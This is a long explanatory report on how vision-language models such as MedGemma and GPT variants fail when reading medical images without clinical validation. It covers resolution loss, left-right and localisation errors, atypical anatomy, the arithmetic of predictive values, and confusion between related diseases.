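# Using vision-language models for medical diagnosis without clinical validation: how they fail and what must be tested first

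## How these systems answer questions about medical images, and what clinical validation is

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text and produces text. A user can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether a lung has collapsed, and it returns a sentence or a full report. Researchers call this task visual question answering. Older medical image software mostly looked for a few findings that its makers chose in advance, and returned a score or a mark on the picture. A vision-language model accepts any question about any picture, which makes it more flexible and much harder to test.

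Patients already upload scans to vision-language models, and hospitals can buy these systems for their staff. Most of these systems lack clinical validation for diagnosis in ordinary care. Clinical validation is evidence that a system does its stated job safely for the patients, users and setting it is meant for.

### From X-ray to sentence

MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google lets anyone download, is a convenient example because Google has published so much about how it works. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh, Jaroensri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with two main parts, an image encoder and a language model.

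Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder, a neural network with about 400 million adjustable numbers, divides the picture into a grid of small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, mixing in information from the surrounding patches. It passes on 256 of these lists per image, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. The lists are called visual tokens, after the text tokens, or word fragments, that language models work on. An adapter, a layer connecting the encoder to the language model, then puts the visual tokens into a form the language model can use. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes the same arrangement in several other X-ray report generators.

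The language model then receives the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Google's team took the most probable token each time when testing MedGemma on medical benchmarks. Chat products usually pick tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same X-ray and question can produce different answers.

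In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a succinct description of a chest X-ray. MedGemma's answer mentions a large pneumothorax on the left (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a chest tube in place, and a possible nodule in the right upper lobe. The radiologist reported air and some fluid around an incompletely expanded left lung, plus multiple nodules on the right, highly suspicious for metastases. The model identified the most conspicuous problem but left out the fluid and reported only one possible nodule where the radiologist saw a probable spread of cancer. A reader couldn't detect these errors from the wording, since a careful radiologist would also write "possible nodule" if the film showed one doubtful spot.

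### Where detail gets lost

Some of the loss comes from resizing and encoding the image. Digital chest X-rays often measure 2,000 pixels or more on a side, and shrinking a 2,000-pixel square to 896 pixels on a side leaves about one pixel for every five. A hairline fracture may then be only a pixel or two wide. The encoder then compresses the remaining 800,000 or so pixels into 256 tokens, on average one for each 56-by-56-pixel square.

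The effect of low resolution on accuracy is less clear in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Google's team found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well even at 448 by 448 pixels. Averaged over 13 chest X-ray findings, their encoder did slightly better at that size than an older Google model did at 1280 by 1280. It was better on some findings, including fractures, and worse on others, including pneumonia and fluid around the lung. Resolution is one of several limits, and only testing each finding will show which ones suffer.

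The encoder's training also affects which details reach the language model. Google tuned the encoder on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, but about 32.6 million were patches of microscope slides. The other 635,000 were X-rays, scans, skin photographs, eye photographs and journal figures. For the next version, Sellergren, Gao and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the language model further (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Such training cannot recover a detail the encoder drops, because the language model receives only the encoder's tokens.

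CT scans lose more information than single images do. A CT study is a stack of slices, often several hundred, and Google trained the first MedGemma on single slices. It selected many of these because a radiologist's report had identified the slice as abnormal, so a person had already done the searching. A patient who uploads one slice has to repeat that search without a radiologist's training, and the model cannot report a tumour on a slice it never received. MedGemma 1.5 takes up to 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens. When a study has more, the software keeps 85 evenly spaced slices. From a stack of 340 it keeps every fourth slice, so it can miss a small lesion that lies between them. Scans also lose some distinctions between shades of grey, because the encoder works with 256 levels per colour channel while CT densities span a couple of thousand units. To preserve more of them, Google puts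 the full range in the red channel and narrower ranges, for soft tissue and for the brain, in green and blue.

Google tested MedGemma 1.5 on yes-or-no questions about CT studies, such as whether a scan showed a bleed in the head. Each condition had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so random guessing would get about 50% right. MedGemma 1.5 got 61.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's far larger general-purpose model, got 61.0%. Google Research calls these abilities early and imperfect.

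The wording of an answer doesn't reveal whether the visual tokens carried a clear finding, because the language model has learned from a very large number of radiologists' reports and can reproduce their phrasing either way. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) obtained confident descriptions of images that they had never supplied. A milder, accidental version of this problem affected Google's MedGemma 4B. The model released on 20 May 2025 lacked the token that marks the end of an image, which subtly degraded its work on images until Google fixed the fault on 9 July. During those weeks, InfoQ (2025) reported, the clinician Vikas Gaur gave the model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model described it as normal. This is one case, and nobody has shown that the missing token caused the error. Still, a person reading only the answer could not have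 told that anything was wrong with the model.

### Three kinds of system, and how each reaches patients

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are sold for any use and reach patients directly. Their use for health is enormous. In OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the company counted more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users who do so in a given week. Health accounts for over 5% of all messages. These are a seller's figures, but independent ones point the same way. The researchers behind Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of American adults, covering July 2025 to June 2026. They found that 10.2% were mainly about health and medicine, the largest of 28 subjects, and that 49% of the panel had at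 least one conversation touching on it. (The two percentages differ partly because OpenAI counts messages worldwide, and Rutgers counts whole conversations in one country.)

Neither count reports uploaded images separately, and most of these conversations probably contain none. But *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some users upload blood tests and medical scans. Some also diagnose themselves when they have little access to a doctor, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). About seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Healthcare Dive, so there is often no professional available to correct a bad answer.

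OpenAI has built on this demand. It let American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), and in November 2026 it offered health organisations a version with "improved clinical answers" (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). The company says the consumer service is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*ChatGPT навчився працювати з медичними даними*, 2026).

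Medical models, which developers have trained or tuned on medical images and text, usually go through more steps before they reach users. Google publishes MedGemma for other developers, who may adapt it and build it into a product. The technology news site The Decoder names two early adopters, both of which use the model for text. A Malaysian firm uses it in a chat interface for treatment guidelines, and Taiwan's health insurer ran it over 30,000 pathology reports.

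Google states in the model card that MedGemma's outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment and need independent verification. It also says developers must validate any product on data representative of the setting where it will be used. Google had evaluated the first version mainly on single images and had not evaluated it on conversations of several turns. On its *MedGemma* page for developers, Google says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade". According to The Decoder, the licence forbids using the model for direct medical diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval.

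Medical models read some types of image better than general models and others worse, so the word "medical" in a model's description is a better guide to its training data than to its error rate. In Google's own 2026 comparison, MedGemma 1.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on microscope patches (70.0% against 59.1%) and on grading diabetic eye disease (76.8% against 63.4%), both areas in which it had trained heavily, but lost on skin conditions (73.5% against 84.0%). Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, compared older and smaller models and found that the medical ones mostly led on image types from their own training. After light tuning on the task, the general models overtook the untuned medical ones in every such comparison.

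Authorised medical devices are finished products that a regulator has allowed onto the market for a particular purpose, and they normally reach patients through a hospital or clinic that buys them. The authorisation covers the product and its purpose. A developer could take one underlying model, obtain authorisation for a narrow tool built on it, and the model itself would remain unvalidated for everything else. (Which software legally counts as a device is a separate question, and the answer varies by country.)

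Unvalidated use can therefore happen without anyone intending harm. A patient may photograph a scan and ask a chatbot about it, or a hurried doctor may paste an image into a chatbot that the hospital bought for paperwork. A developer may copy Google's sample code, which in about twenty lines assigns the model the role of an expert radiologist and has it describe an X-ray from Wikimedia. Google DeepMind's *High-dimensional medical imaging* page lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the suggested applications, some way above the warning against direct clinical use. Google addresses that warning to developers, and a patient using somebody's app has probably never read it.

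### Intended use and the arithmetic of alarms

Validation has to start from a statement of intended use, which covers the system's purpose, the images and patients it will be used on, and who acts on its output. "Flags possible pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adults in an emergency department, so that a radiologist reads those films first" is specific enough to determine which cases belong in the test and what harm an error could cause. "Reads chest X-rays" is too vague to test. A general-purpose chatbot has no statement of intended use for X-rays, so a good result for one use doesn't show that it works for others.

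Once the use is fixed, four numbers describe how often a yes-or-no answer is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it identifies as not having it. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The predictive values measure this, and they depend on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

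Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 people use it for a disease that 2% of them have.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| All-clear | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 180 ÷ 1,160, or about 15.5%, so more than five in six positive results are false, even though most people would describe the system as 90% accurate. The negative predictive value is 99.8%, but 20 people with the disease are wrongly cleared. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that cleared everyone would be right 98% of the time and detect no cases.

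If half of the 10,000 had the disease, the same system's alarms would be right 90% of the time. Developers often build test sets with that balance, as Google did for its CT questions, so the alarms will look far more trustworthy in testing than in a population where the disease is rare. Written answers also give hospitals no threshold to adjust. A conventional classifier gives a score, and a hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer cases, though it will get more false alarms. MedGemma produced text instead of probabilities, so Google's team scored its CT answers as plain yes or no.

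### The stages of evidence

Evidence for a medical system accumulates roughly in this order:

1. **Benchmark:** developers score the system on a fixed set of stored questions with known answers.
2. **External validation:** testers use cases from institutions that supplied no training data.
3. **Reader study:** clinicians read the same cases with and without the system.
4. **Prospective study:** clinicians or patients use it on new cases as they arrive, and researchers follow what happens.
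5. **Monitoring:** after release, the maker and the hospital keep checking for errors and for changes in performance.

Most of Google's published evidence on MedGemma belongs to the first stage, though tests on some chest X-ray collections from outside its training data reach into the second. Beyond automatic scoring, Google's team had one radiologist compare 306 generated chest X-ray reports with the originals. The radiologist knew which were which, and the films came from a collection that had also supplied training reports. The radiologist judged that 81% of the generated reports would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one. For abnormal films, only 49% of the generated reports were as good as the original or better. No clinician in that exercise used MedGemma to read a film, and no patient's care depended on it. Google's team describes automated benchmarks as "only the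 first step" towards validating real-world usefulness, and a peer-reviewed survey, *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (2026), calls prospective clinical trials essential.

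## Confusing one body region, organ or side with another

A model can detect an abnormality but give the wrong location. It may name the wrong body region or organ, such as the leg instead of the arm or the spleen instead of the liver. It may name the right organ on the wrong side (a side error). It may get a relative position wrong, for example by describing a tumour as in front of a blood vessel when it is behind it. Or it may name the right organ but point to the wrong spot within it. These four errors have different causes, and a model that avoids one may still make the others.

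Radiologists also make localisation mistakes. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) lists operations on the wrong side and at the wrong level of the spine among the results. Side errors also occur in radiologists' written reports, and *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* describes the research on them as sparse.

### Naming the region and the organ

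The best scores for recognising a body region come from a test that could not have shown whether models confuse one region with another. *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences* (Salbas and Buyuktoka, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 130 brain MRI images without abnormal findings. All three models correctly identified the kind of scan and the body region in every image. But every image showed a brain, so a program that always replied "brain" would also have scored 100% on the region question.

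It did reveal confusion between MRI sequences, the scanner settings that make different tissues look bright or dark. ChatGPT-4o named the sequence correctly for 97.7% of the images, Gemini for 93.1% and Claude for 73.1%. Claude misidentified all ten images from one sequence. This matters for diagnosis because a bright spot can mean a fresh stroke on one sequence and an old scar on another. In one answer, Gemini mistook the sequence of a normal brain image and mentioned Susac syndrome, a rare disease of small blood vessels.

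Ultrasound is harder because the picture shows only a narrow wedge of tissue, and the model has only the image, without the operator's knowledge of where the probe is. Salbas and Buyuktoka cite an earlier test in which region recognition reached 100% on X-rays but only 60.9% on ultrasound. Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *From Anatomy to Pathology*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92 ultrasound images from textbooks. They gave the model each image twice, once alone and once with a short code for the probe's position, such as RUQ for the right upper quadrant of the abdomen. The code named no organ or suspected disease.

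| Answers fully correct | Image alone | Image and probe code |
|---|---|---|
| View or plane | 58.7% | 88.0% |
| Anatomy | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| Disease finding | 35.9% | 48.9% |

The code removed most of the anatomy errors and far fewer of the disease errors. Even with it, the model missed or mislabelled the disease in 26 of 58 abnormal images and reported disease in 16 of 34 normal ones. The code may also have helped by narrowing down which organs to expect, so the higher anatomy score does not prove that the model saw the organs any better. A hospital system could pass such a code along automatically. A patient who uploads a screenshot probably won't know to include it. (Someone has also reported fetal ultrasound software for mislabelling body parts, a case that belongs with the regulators' rules below.)

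Few studies sort a model's mistakes by type. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two experts sort the mistakes of LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, into four categories: the wrong type of image, confusion about side or spatial position, the wrong anatomical structure, and a location that was too vague, such as "right lung" where the reference had "right lower lobe". In 40 captions for mixed medical images, the experts found 11 errors of image type, 5 of side or position and 6 of anatomical structure. In 40 chest X-ray reports, they found 3 errors of side or position and 9 vague locations.

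After further training on medical examples, errors of side or position in the X-ray reports fell from 3 to 1, while vague locations rose from 9 to 24. With counts this small, the fall may be chance. It may also result from the vagueness, since reports with fewer exact locations have fewer chances to get one wrong. An evaluation that counted only errors of side or position would have shown an improvement and missed the rise in vague locations.

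### Left and right on a scan

Radiologists view a frontal chest X-ray as though the patient were facing them, so the patient's left appears on the right of the image. They view cross-sectional CT slices as though from the patient's feet, which also puts the patient's left on the right. "Left kidney" always means the kidney on the patient's left, so it appears in the right half of an ordinary abdominal slice.

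In everyday photographs, a person's left side appears on the right of the picture if they face the camera and on the left if they face away. Captions may also use "left" to mean the left of the picture. A model trained on such photographs could correctly describe where the left kidney is in the body and still place it in the wrong half of a scan.

X-ray films usually carry a small letter L or R to prevent confusion between left and right. Without it, an accidentally mirrored normal film looks much like a correct film of a patient whose organs are reversed. A chatbot faces this problem when a patient photographs a film from behind or the patient's phone mirrors the photograph.

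### Pointing to the right place

To test whether a model can find an organ, researchers ask it for a box around the organ and compare that box with one drawn by a person. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If one of two equal squares is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, they share half a square and together cover one and a half, so the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. A shift of a third of the width gives 0.5, a common threshold for counting a box as correct.

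The score penalizes errors more heavily on small targets. Two 200-pixel squares offset by 20 pixels score 0.82, but two 40-pixel squares with the same offset score only 0.33. If a model draws its box around a whole organ and the lesion fills 5% of that box, the score is 0.05, even though the box contains the lesion.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, used this score on 418 queries, such as "Locate the liver", about 168 images. The images came from SLAKE, a public collection of radiology images with boxes around organs and abnormalities. They compared the models with a rule that always draws the same box in the centre of the image. They also counted side swaps, where the centre of the model's box fell in the opposite half of the image from the true box. This count covered the 56 queries per model that named a side and received a readable box.

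| System | Mean overlap | Smallest quarter of targets | Largest quarter | Side swaps, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 0.056 | 0.438 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 | 0.102 | 0.193 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 0.033 | 0.310 | 42 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.228 | 41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.212 | 3 |
| Fixed centre box | 0.10 | – | – | – |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the fixed centre box, a larger margin than Chen and colleagues' summary ("at or barely above") suggests. It still performed poorly, with only 17.9% of its boxes reaching an overlap of 0.5. Two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0.07 and 0.05, below that baseline, so medical training had not taught them to place boxes accurately. The models nearly always returned a readable box, so the low scores reflect wrong locations rather than formatting errors.

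On the smallest quarter of targets, GPT-5.5's overlap fell to 0.056. Part of this drop occurs because the same error in position lowers the overlap score more on a small target. But Chen and colleagues also found that models asked to locate a lesion tended to draw a box around the whole organ or a quarter of the image. On one small lung cancer, four of the five models shown missed the target entirely. Small targets often matter most, because a patient who uploads a scan is more likely to need help finding a nodule than a lung.

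The exact position of a tube or catheter can be critical, since a misplaced breathing tube can leave a lung without air. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* reports a test of three models on chest X-rays. The best model was fairly good at detecting a breathing tube, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.90. But all three models performed at chance when judging whether a device was badly placed, for every type of device. Two radiologists scored higher than all three models on every task.

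Models with better overlap scores did not always make fewer side swaps. Gemini-2.5-Pro drew very poor boxes but put 53 of 56 on the correct side, while GPT-5.1 had better overlap but put 42 on the wrong side. GPT-5.5 made no swaps, though zero in 56 is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 differed this much despite coming from the same company, so a hospital that has tested one version for side errors knows little about how the next will perform.

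A model that guessed the side would make about 28 swaps in 56 queries. GPT-5.1 made 42 and GLM-4V-Plus made 41, and guessing would produce at least 41 swaps less than once in a thousand attempts. The real odds are less extreme because one image often supplies both a left and a right organ, so those queries are not independent. Still, ignorance alone should not make a model do so much worse than chance. A plausible explanation is that these models often misread the display convention and place the patient's left on the left of the picture. This is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not draw. Inconsistent labels in the dataset are a less likely cause, since GPT-5.5 agreed with the labels all 56 times.

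The wrong convention can't fully explain the swaps, because it would produce them on nearly every query. A rate of 75% would fit a model that applied the wrong convention half the time and guessed the other half, but it would equally fit one that switched between the wrong convention and the right one. Telling the model which side of the picture is the patient's left would help to separate these explanations. If the swaps then fell towards zero, the convention was the whole problem. If they fell only to about a quarter, the model was still guessing on half of the queries and getting half of those wrong. A developer might fix an error of convention with one sentence in the prompt, but that wouldn't stop the model from guessing.

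### Answers from typical anatomy

A model could also name the correct side without using the image. The liver is on the right in almost everyone, so a model trained on enough anatomy text can answer most questions about its position. Wolf and colleagues built a benchmark called MIRP to test whether models use the image. They took 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans and located each structure with TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines organs automatically. For each slice, they asked a yes-or-no question about the relative position of two structures, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. They rotated and flipped the slices at random so that knowing normal anatomy was no longer enough to answer. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions. They instructed the models to answer from the image and not from knowledge of anatomy.

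GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored about 50%, no better than chance, when asked about the relative positions of two structures in CT slices. Wolf and colleagues then marked the structures with letters, numbers or coloured dots and gave both the marker and the organ's name in the question. GPT-4o improved only to about 60%. When they kept the same slices and markers but removed the organ names from the question, asking only, for example, whether letter A was below letter B, GPT-4o scored over 85% and Pixtral, which did best with dots, scored over 75%. Both models could compare two positions in a CT image, but they did much worse when the question named the organs.

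The results on left-right questions support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's answers matched the picture 50.6% of the time and normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. On its own, this comparison has a weakness, because "to the right of the stomach" can mean the patient's right, which would make the anatomical answer reasonable. But "above" and "below" are not ambiguous in a picture, and overall accuracy was at chance with those questions included. The test without organ names is stronger evidence. The case is weaker still for Janus Pro and Llama 3.2, which struggled to compare markers even on a blank white background and may simply be bad at judging positions.

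GPT-4o and Pixtral also beat chance only in the two arrangements where the patient's left was on the left of the picture. They did not correct for the normal radiological view, which puts the patient's left on the right. This fits the explanation above for GPT-5.1's side errors, though GPT-4o is an older model and the task was different.

MIRP uses single slices, general-purpose models and software from 2024 and early 2025. Two newer benchmarks use similar questions about whole CT scans. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) has about 31,000 questions on position and size from 2,375 scans. *Lost in Volume* (2026) tested eight medical models built for three-dimensional scans, with questions about side, height, depth and which structures are next to each other. It also found that the models relied too much on prior knowledge.

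### Patients whose anatomy is not typical

A model that assumes typical anatomy instead of reading the image should fail on patients whose anatomy is atypical. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues tested this in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) with 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matched images of ordinary anatomy. They asked basic questions, such as how many kidneys an image showed. The average accuracy of 25 models fell from 71% on ordinary anatomy to 28% on the variants. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the variants, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%. The accuracy of three medical students fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%, so the images were not especially hard to read.

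In most of their mistakes, the models described normal anatomy instead of the patient's. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. In situs inversus, a mirror-image reversal of the organs, most models placed the tip of the heart on the left when it was on the right.

The obvious fixes did little. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual helped most of them by 4 to 14 percentage points. In one family of models, a version with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest scored less than one point higher on the variants. Letting three leading models reason for longer changed their scores by 1 to 4 points. When leading models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images, so a doctor would rarely get a warning.

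Situs inversus occurs in about 1 in 10,000 people, and a horseshoe kidney, one form of fused kidney, in about 1 in 500. A hospital that scans 100,000 patients can therefore expect about 10 with situs inversus and 200 with a horseshoe kidney. A random test set of 500 cases would probably include nobody with situs inversus, so a system that failed on all such patients could still get an excellent score. Testers therefore have to collect these cases on purpose. They also need patients whose anatomy has changed through surgery or disease, such as those with a removed or transplanted kidney or with organs pushed aside by a tumour. For these patients, the image may be the only sign that the usual answer is wrong, and MIRP suggests that models rely too little on the image.

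Adding software that outlines the organs may not protect patients whose organs are reversed. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such software could place the markers automatically. Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, mirrored CT scans from left to right and ran two of these programs on them, including the one behind MIRP. Neither is a vision-language model. Both labelled each kidney by its side of the image, which would be correct for a patient with reversed organs, since a kidney on the left is a left kidney. But neither found the spleen or gallbladder on the mirrored scans, and both found only part of the liver. In the example Rassekh shows, both programs swapped the spleen and liver labels. Automatic markers would then give a vision-language model false information about patients whose anatomy doesn't match what it has learned.

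These images were reversed artificially, and images of a real patient with situs inversus may differ in other ways. Mirroring is still an easy first test because it requires neither patients with this rare condition nor an expert to mark the organs.

### Where left and right are represented

A study of how vision-language models represent position gives some idea of where left-right errors could arise. The image encoder attaches a code to each image patch that records its row and column. The model could in principle distinguish left from right using this code, the contents of the patches, or the order in which the language model receives the visual tokens.

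*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 383 questions about which of two objects in an everyday picture was to the left or right of the other. Cui and colleagues left every pixel alone and mirrored only the column numbers in the encoder, so that the patch at the far left carried the number for the far right. The answers then matched those for a truly flipped picture 84% to 93% of the time, compared with 6% to 20% without the edit. Separately mirroring the position numbers on the language model's side changed at most 2.8% of the answers that a model had got right on both the original and the flipped picture. When they removed the encoder's column numbers altogether, accuracy on left and right fell to about chance in the models they tried.

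The headline figure overstates how precisely the code controls the answer, because each question had only two options and any disturbance that changed an answer produced the "flipped" one. Cui and colleagues checked this by shuffling the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it. The order of the objects in the code therefore matters, but shuffles that kept the order also changed many answers.

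This work included no medical models or scans. If medical models are built the same way, the encoder supplies the picture's left and right, and the language model has to translate these into the patient's left and right. Errors in applying the left-right convention would then arise in the translation, and better image resolution would not fix them. This is also an inference. Cui and colleagues also found that in 64% to 93% of the remaining errors, the answer stayed the same when they swapped the two objects in the question. A model that replies "left" whichever object is the subject may have failed to find the objects or to connect the direction to them.

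There is some evidence that the side named in a medical model's reasoning has only a weak effect on its final answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edited single details in the written reasoning of two medical models and measured how often the answer changed to match. When the edited reasoning was presented in a new prompt, the two models' answers followed changes about whether a finding was present 42.4% and 71.9% of the time. For changes between left and right, the figures were 3.4% and 26.3%, the lowest for any detail with medical content. Some categories contained fewer than 25 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A doctor who reads "left" in a model's reasoning should still check that the conclusion names the same side.

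### Cropping, retraining and other remedies

Chen and colleagues found that models answered anatomy questions less accurately when shown only the relevant part of the image. For 589 questions, they cropped each image to the box that SLAKE's human annotators had drawn, so the models no longer had to find the region themselves. On questions with short fixed answers, GPT-5.5 fell from 84.8% with the whole image to 66.8% with the crop, Gemini-3-Flash from 78.3% to 66.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 72.7% to 64.3%. GPT-5.1 lost about one point. Most of the models also lost accuracy when they cropped the images to their own boxes.

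Chen and colleagues think the crop removes context that the models need, such as neighbouring organs and clues to which side of the body is shown. This is plausible, since a tight crop around one kidney may not show whether it is the left or the right. But the models may also do badly on crops because crops look unlike the images they were trained on, and the experiment can't rule this out. Testing the models on crops of the same size at random locations, or on wider crops around the same target, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a developer should not assume that zooming in makes an answer safer.

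Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 7,765 medical questions and answers. Its accuracy on SLAKE's short-answer questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it lost the ability to produce bounding boxes. On the 418 location queries, it returned only coarse phrases such as "Left Lung". The training would have looked successful from the answer scores alone, even though the model could no longer show which part of the image an answer referred to.

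They then repeated the training with some location examples mixed in. When the boxes in those examples were shuffled, the model produced a box every time, but the boxes were useless, with a mean overlap of 0.02. With correct boxes, which made up about 15% of the mix, the overlap reached 0.36 on images outside the training data, well above the 0.24 of GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Short-answer accuracy was 78.4%. On the smallest quarter of targets, the overlap rose from 0.012 to 0.237, though this was measured over all test images, including some the model had trained on.

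So a developer can train a model to point more accurately, at least for one model on one collection of images. But an overlap of 0.36 is only slightly better than that of two identical squares, one shifted by half its width. Chen and colleagues' table of side swaps does not include the retrained model, so a hospital would still need to know whether the model's boxes are on the correct side.

Other researchers have kept the whole image and tried to direct the model's attention, meaning the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes at a given step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, worked with three doctors to build about 28,000 questions, each tied to a marked region. Eight medical models concentrated less of their attention on the relevant region in medical images than in everyday photographs. Without retraining the models, Liu and colleagues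 then suppressed attention to regions that seemed irrelevant and reported better scores on six benchmarks. Attention is an indirect measure, since a model can give weight to a region and still misread it. Better benchmark scores also don't show that the models confused left and right less often.

One remedy for confusing left and right is to analyze each side separately. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system with separate components for the left and right of the chest, and another that combines their findings into one report. Each side's component matched the radiologist's report much better on its own side than on the other, and the developers report that the combined reports were better at distinguishing left from right.

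Kim and colleagues used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They made many of the worse answers by changing one detail, such as "right" to "left", and also paired images that differed in the same way. This raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about side and spatial position from 26.6% to about 36%, compared with 30.2% after ordinary training on medical examples. The model still got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong. Until models do much better, hospitals will need separate checks that catch a wrong region or side before a report reaches anyone.

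## Mistaking one disease for a related one

A model can locate a finding correctly and still mislabel it. It may label a melanoma as a harmless growth, or a recent stroke as an old one. Readers rarely notice this kind of mistake because the wrong label fits the image about as well as the right one.

### Why related diseases are hard to separate

Different diseases can look the same on an image. On a brain MRI with contrast dye, an abscess, a glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) and a tumour that has spread from another organ can all appear as a bright ring around a darker centre. A seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) can have the dark colour and uneven border of a melanoma. Doctors tell these conditions apart using further evidence, such as another MRI sequence, a view through a dermatoscope (an illuminated magnifying lens for skin) or a biopsy. A patient who uploads one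 picture may leave out the image needed to distinguish them.

Sometimes a single image is not enough to tell related conditions apart. Mild cognitive impairment and dementia differ mainly in whether the person can still manage daily life, which a brain scan does not show. A small lung nodule that has stayed the same for years is probably harmless, while one that has doubled in size is suspicious, and the two can look identical on a single scan. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images, each with and without clinical context. The context had a significant effect on accuracy, though the models scored only between 8.1% and 29.2%.

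*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* reports a larger gap on 68 biopsied skin lesions. DermFlow, a dermatology model given the pictures and the patient's history, ranked the right diagnosis first for 47.1% of them. Claude Sonnet 4, given only the pictures, did so for 8.8%. The two systems differed in both their training and the information they received, so the comparison cannot show how much the history contributed.

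A model can also miss a rare disease because guessing the common one is usually correct. Suppose one disease is 50 times as frequent as another, but the features in an image are five times as common in patients with the rare disease. The common disease is still ten times as likely. A model optimised for overall accuracy will therefore name the common disease and miss every rare case with those features. A doctor can also name the common disease, but order a test for the rare one if missing it would be dangerous.

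In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 100 brain and spine cases. Each model correctly diagnosed fewer than 10% of the congenital and developmental disorders, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of good public images of children's brains. In one case, OpenAI's o1 received coronal (front-view) slices of a multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumour, a rare growth. It suggested mesial temporal sclerosis, a scarring of the hippocampus, although the hippocampus looked normal. Radiologists routinely use coronal slices to look for that scarring, so the model may have responded to the viewing angle.

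Some apparent confusion between related diseases comes from the reference standard, the best available diagnosis against which testers score an answer. An actinic keratosis is a patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into squamous cell carcinoma, and Bowen's disease is a squamous cell carcinoma still confined to the top layer of the skin. These conditions lie on a continuum, and a pathologist has to decide where to divide it. Labels also differ in precision. If the biopsy shows a glioblastoma and the model answers "brain tumour", whether the answer counts as correct depends on the scoring rule.

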